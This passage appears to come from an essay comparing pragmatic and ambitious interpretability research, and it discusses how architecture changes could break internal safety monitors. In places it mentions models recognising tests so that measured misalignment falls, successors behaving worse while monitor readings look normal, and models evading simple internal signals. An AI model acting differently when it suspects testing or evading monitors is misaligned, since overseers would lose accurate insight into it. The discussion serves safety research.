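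Researchers have to calculate a new lens for each model, but Nanda says that ten prompts of 128 tokens seem to be enough. The safety team from earlier could therefore repeat this analysis on every successor instead of relying on old directions. It would still have to check what the new readings meant. Nanda expects many false positives and thinks the lens will miss some important things, so he would use it mostly to generate hypotheses. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a model might carry out a well-practised harmful behaviour automatically, without using the J-space. A successor could then behave worse while its readings looked normal.

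### Measurable tasks or full understanding

Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to aim to reverse engineer networks completely. Nanda writes that progress disappointed the team, and that most existing techniques work poorly on the behaviours that now matter, which involve large models, complex environments and long chains of reasoning. Under the team's new programme, which he calls pragmatic interpretability, researchers choose a goal that would help make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe, then a measurable task that tracks progress towards it, such as finding a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model. They start with simple methods, such as prompting and steering, and develop complicated ones only if those fail.

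The team's experience with sparse autoencoders helps explain the change. It spent much of 2024 on them, judging them partly by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations, but nobody knew how accurate a reconstruction had to be for any practical purpose. The team had also predicted that probes built on the autoencoders' features would work better on unfamiliar data because people could interpret them. According to Nanda, that prediction was mostly false.

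The main advantage of this programme for future systems is that developers can rerun its tasks on each new model to see whether a method still works. But a task reveals only the failures it measures. Anthropic investigated Sonnet 4.5 after its rate of misalignment fell to 0%. If the model's ability to recognise tests had lowered the rate only slightly, the result might have looked like ordinary progress.

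Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on sparse circuits, defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), speaking only for himself. He expects AGI to look very different from current models, so he wants knowledge that applies beyond them. If researchers understand why a safety method works, they have a better idea of which changes would break it. The bracket circuit, which let researchers predict a failure on long lists, is a small example.

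Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures of interpretability that he and his colleagues can devise. He plans to make a model like GPT-1, the first in OpenAI's GPT series, fully interpretable, then apply the lessons to GPT-2. He also suggests using gradient routing to confine a behaviour to one part of a network and making only that part sparse.

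One commenter on Gao's post objected that answering even one question about a model with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in it. Ruling out a bypass poses the same difficulty. Networks also sometimes compensate when researchers remove a component, which makes the component's role harder to establish. The commenter still thought many of the ambitious approaches were more likely to apply to very different future systems. Another commenter suggested that methods based on full understanding might be harder for models to evade than simple internal signals.

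Nanda is more pessimistic about full understanding. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, says Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda pointed out that simple steering had worked better than complex methods in the Sonnet 4.5 audit. Gao is probably right about what kind of knowledge would be most useful for future systems. But sparse circuits have so far provided it only for small models, while simpler methods have already helped test large ones.

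### How quickly recipes change

DeepSeek's two reports, from June and September 2026, show how much a design can change between related models. The newer model has 40 layers, 20 in an encoder and 20 in a decoder. Most prompt tokens skip the full decoder calculation, so long prompts take less computation to process.

A change like this could disable a monitor. When a user told Sonnet 4.5 about taking a dangerous dose of Tylenol, the lens showed "dangerous" and "WARNING" while the model was still processing the message. Gurnee and colleagues took this reading 58% of the way through the network. In a 40-layer network with DeepSeek's newer design, that would be around layer 23, in the decoder. A monitor applied there might find no warning about the prompt, even if the model had detected the danger in an earlier layer.

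Changing the optimiser can matter too, as Bali and colleagues found when they compared Adam with AdamW. If a team needs six months to find and verify a mechanism and the recipe changes every three, its finding will be out of date by the time it is ready to use. Findings about features that persist, such as the transformer's general structure or DeepSeek's experts, should last longer. Two reports from one company aren't enough to establish how quickly closed developers change their recipes.

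As AI systems take on more of the research, they could speed up both these changes and the work of understanding new models. One commenter who supported Gao's programme thought it might succeed in time partly because researchers may be able to automate much of it.

Frequent redesign could also make it cheaper to try an interpretable architecture, because a company that is already comparing architectures could include an interpretable one in the same experiments. If it instead kept the same recipe for years, it would have to pay for new software and test runs just to make its models more interpretable. *Does the Mixer Matter?* describes a comparison in which Kimi Linear's developers found that three recurrent layers per attention layer worked best for a given amount of computing power, but equal numbers of each came close. When two options perform almost equally well, a company could choose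 the more interpretable one and lose little performance.

An interpretable architecture would first have to work with the other components of current models. Gao and colleagues tested weight sparsity in transformers similar to GPT-2, so a developer would need to find out whether it still produces readable circuits when combined with mixture-of-experts layers, compressed attention and recurrent layers. A company that adopted such a design could also drop it from the next model if another architecture were cheaper.
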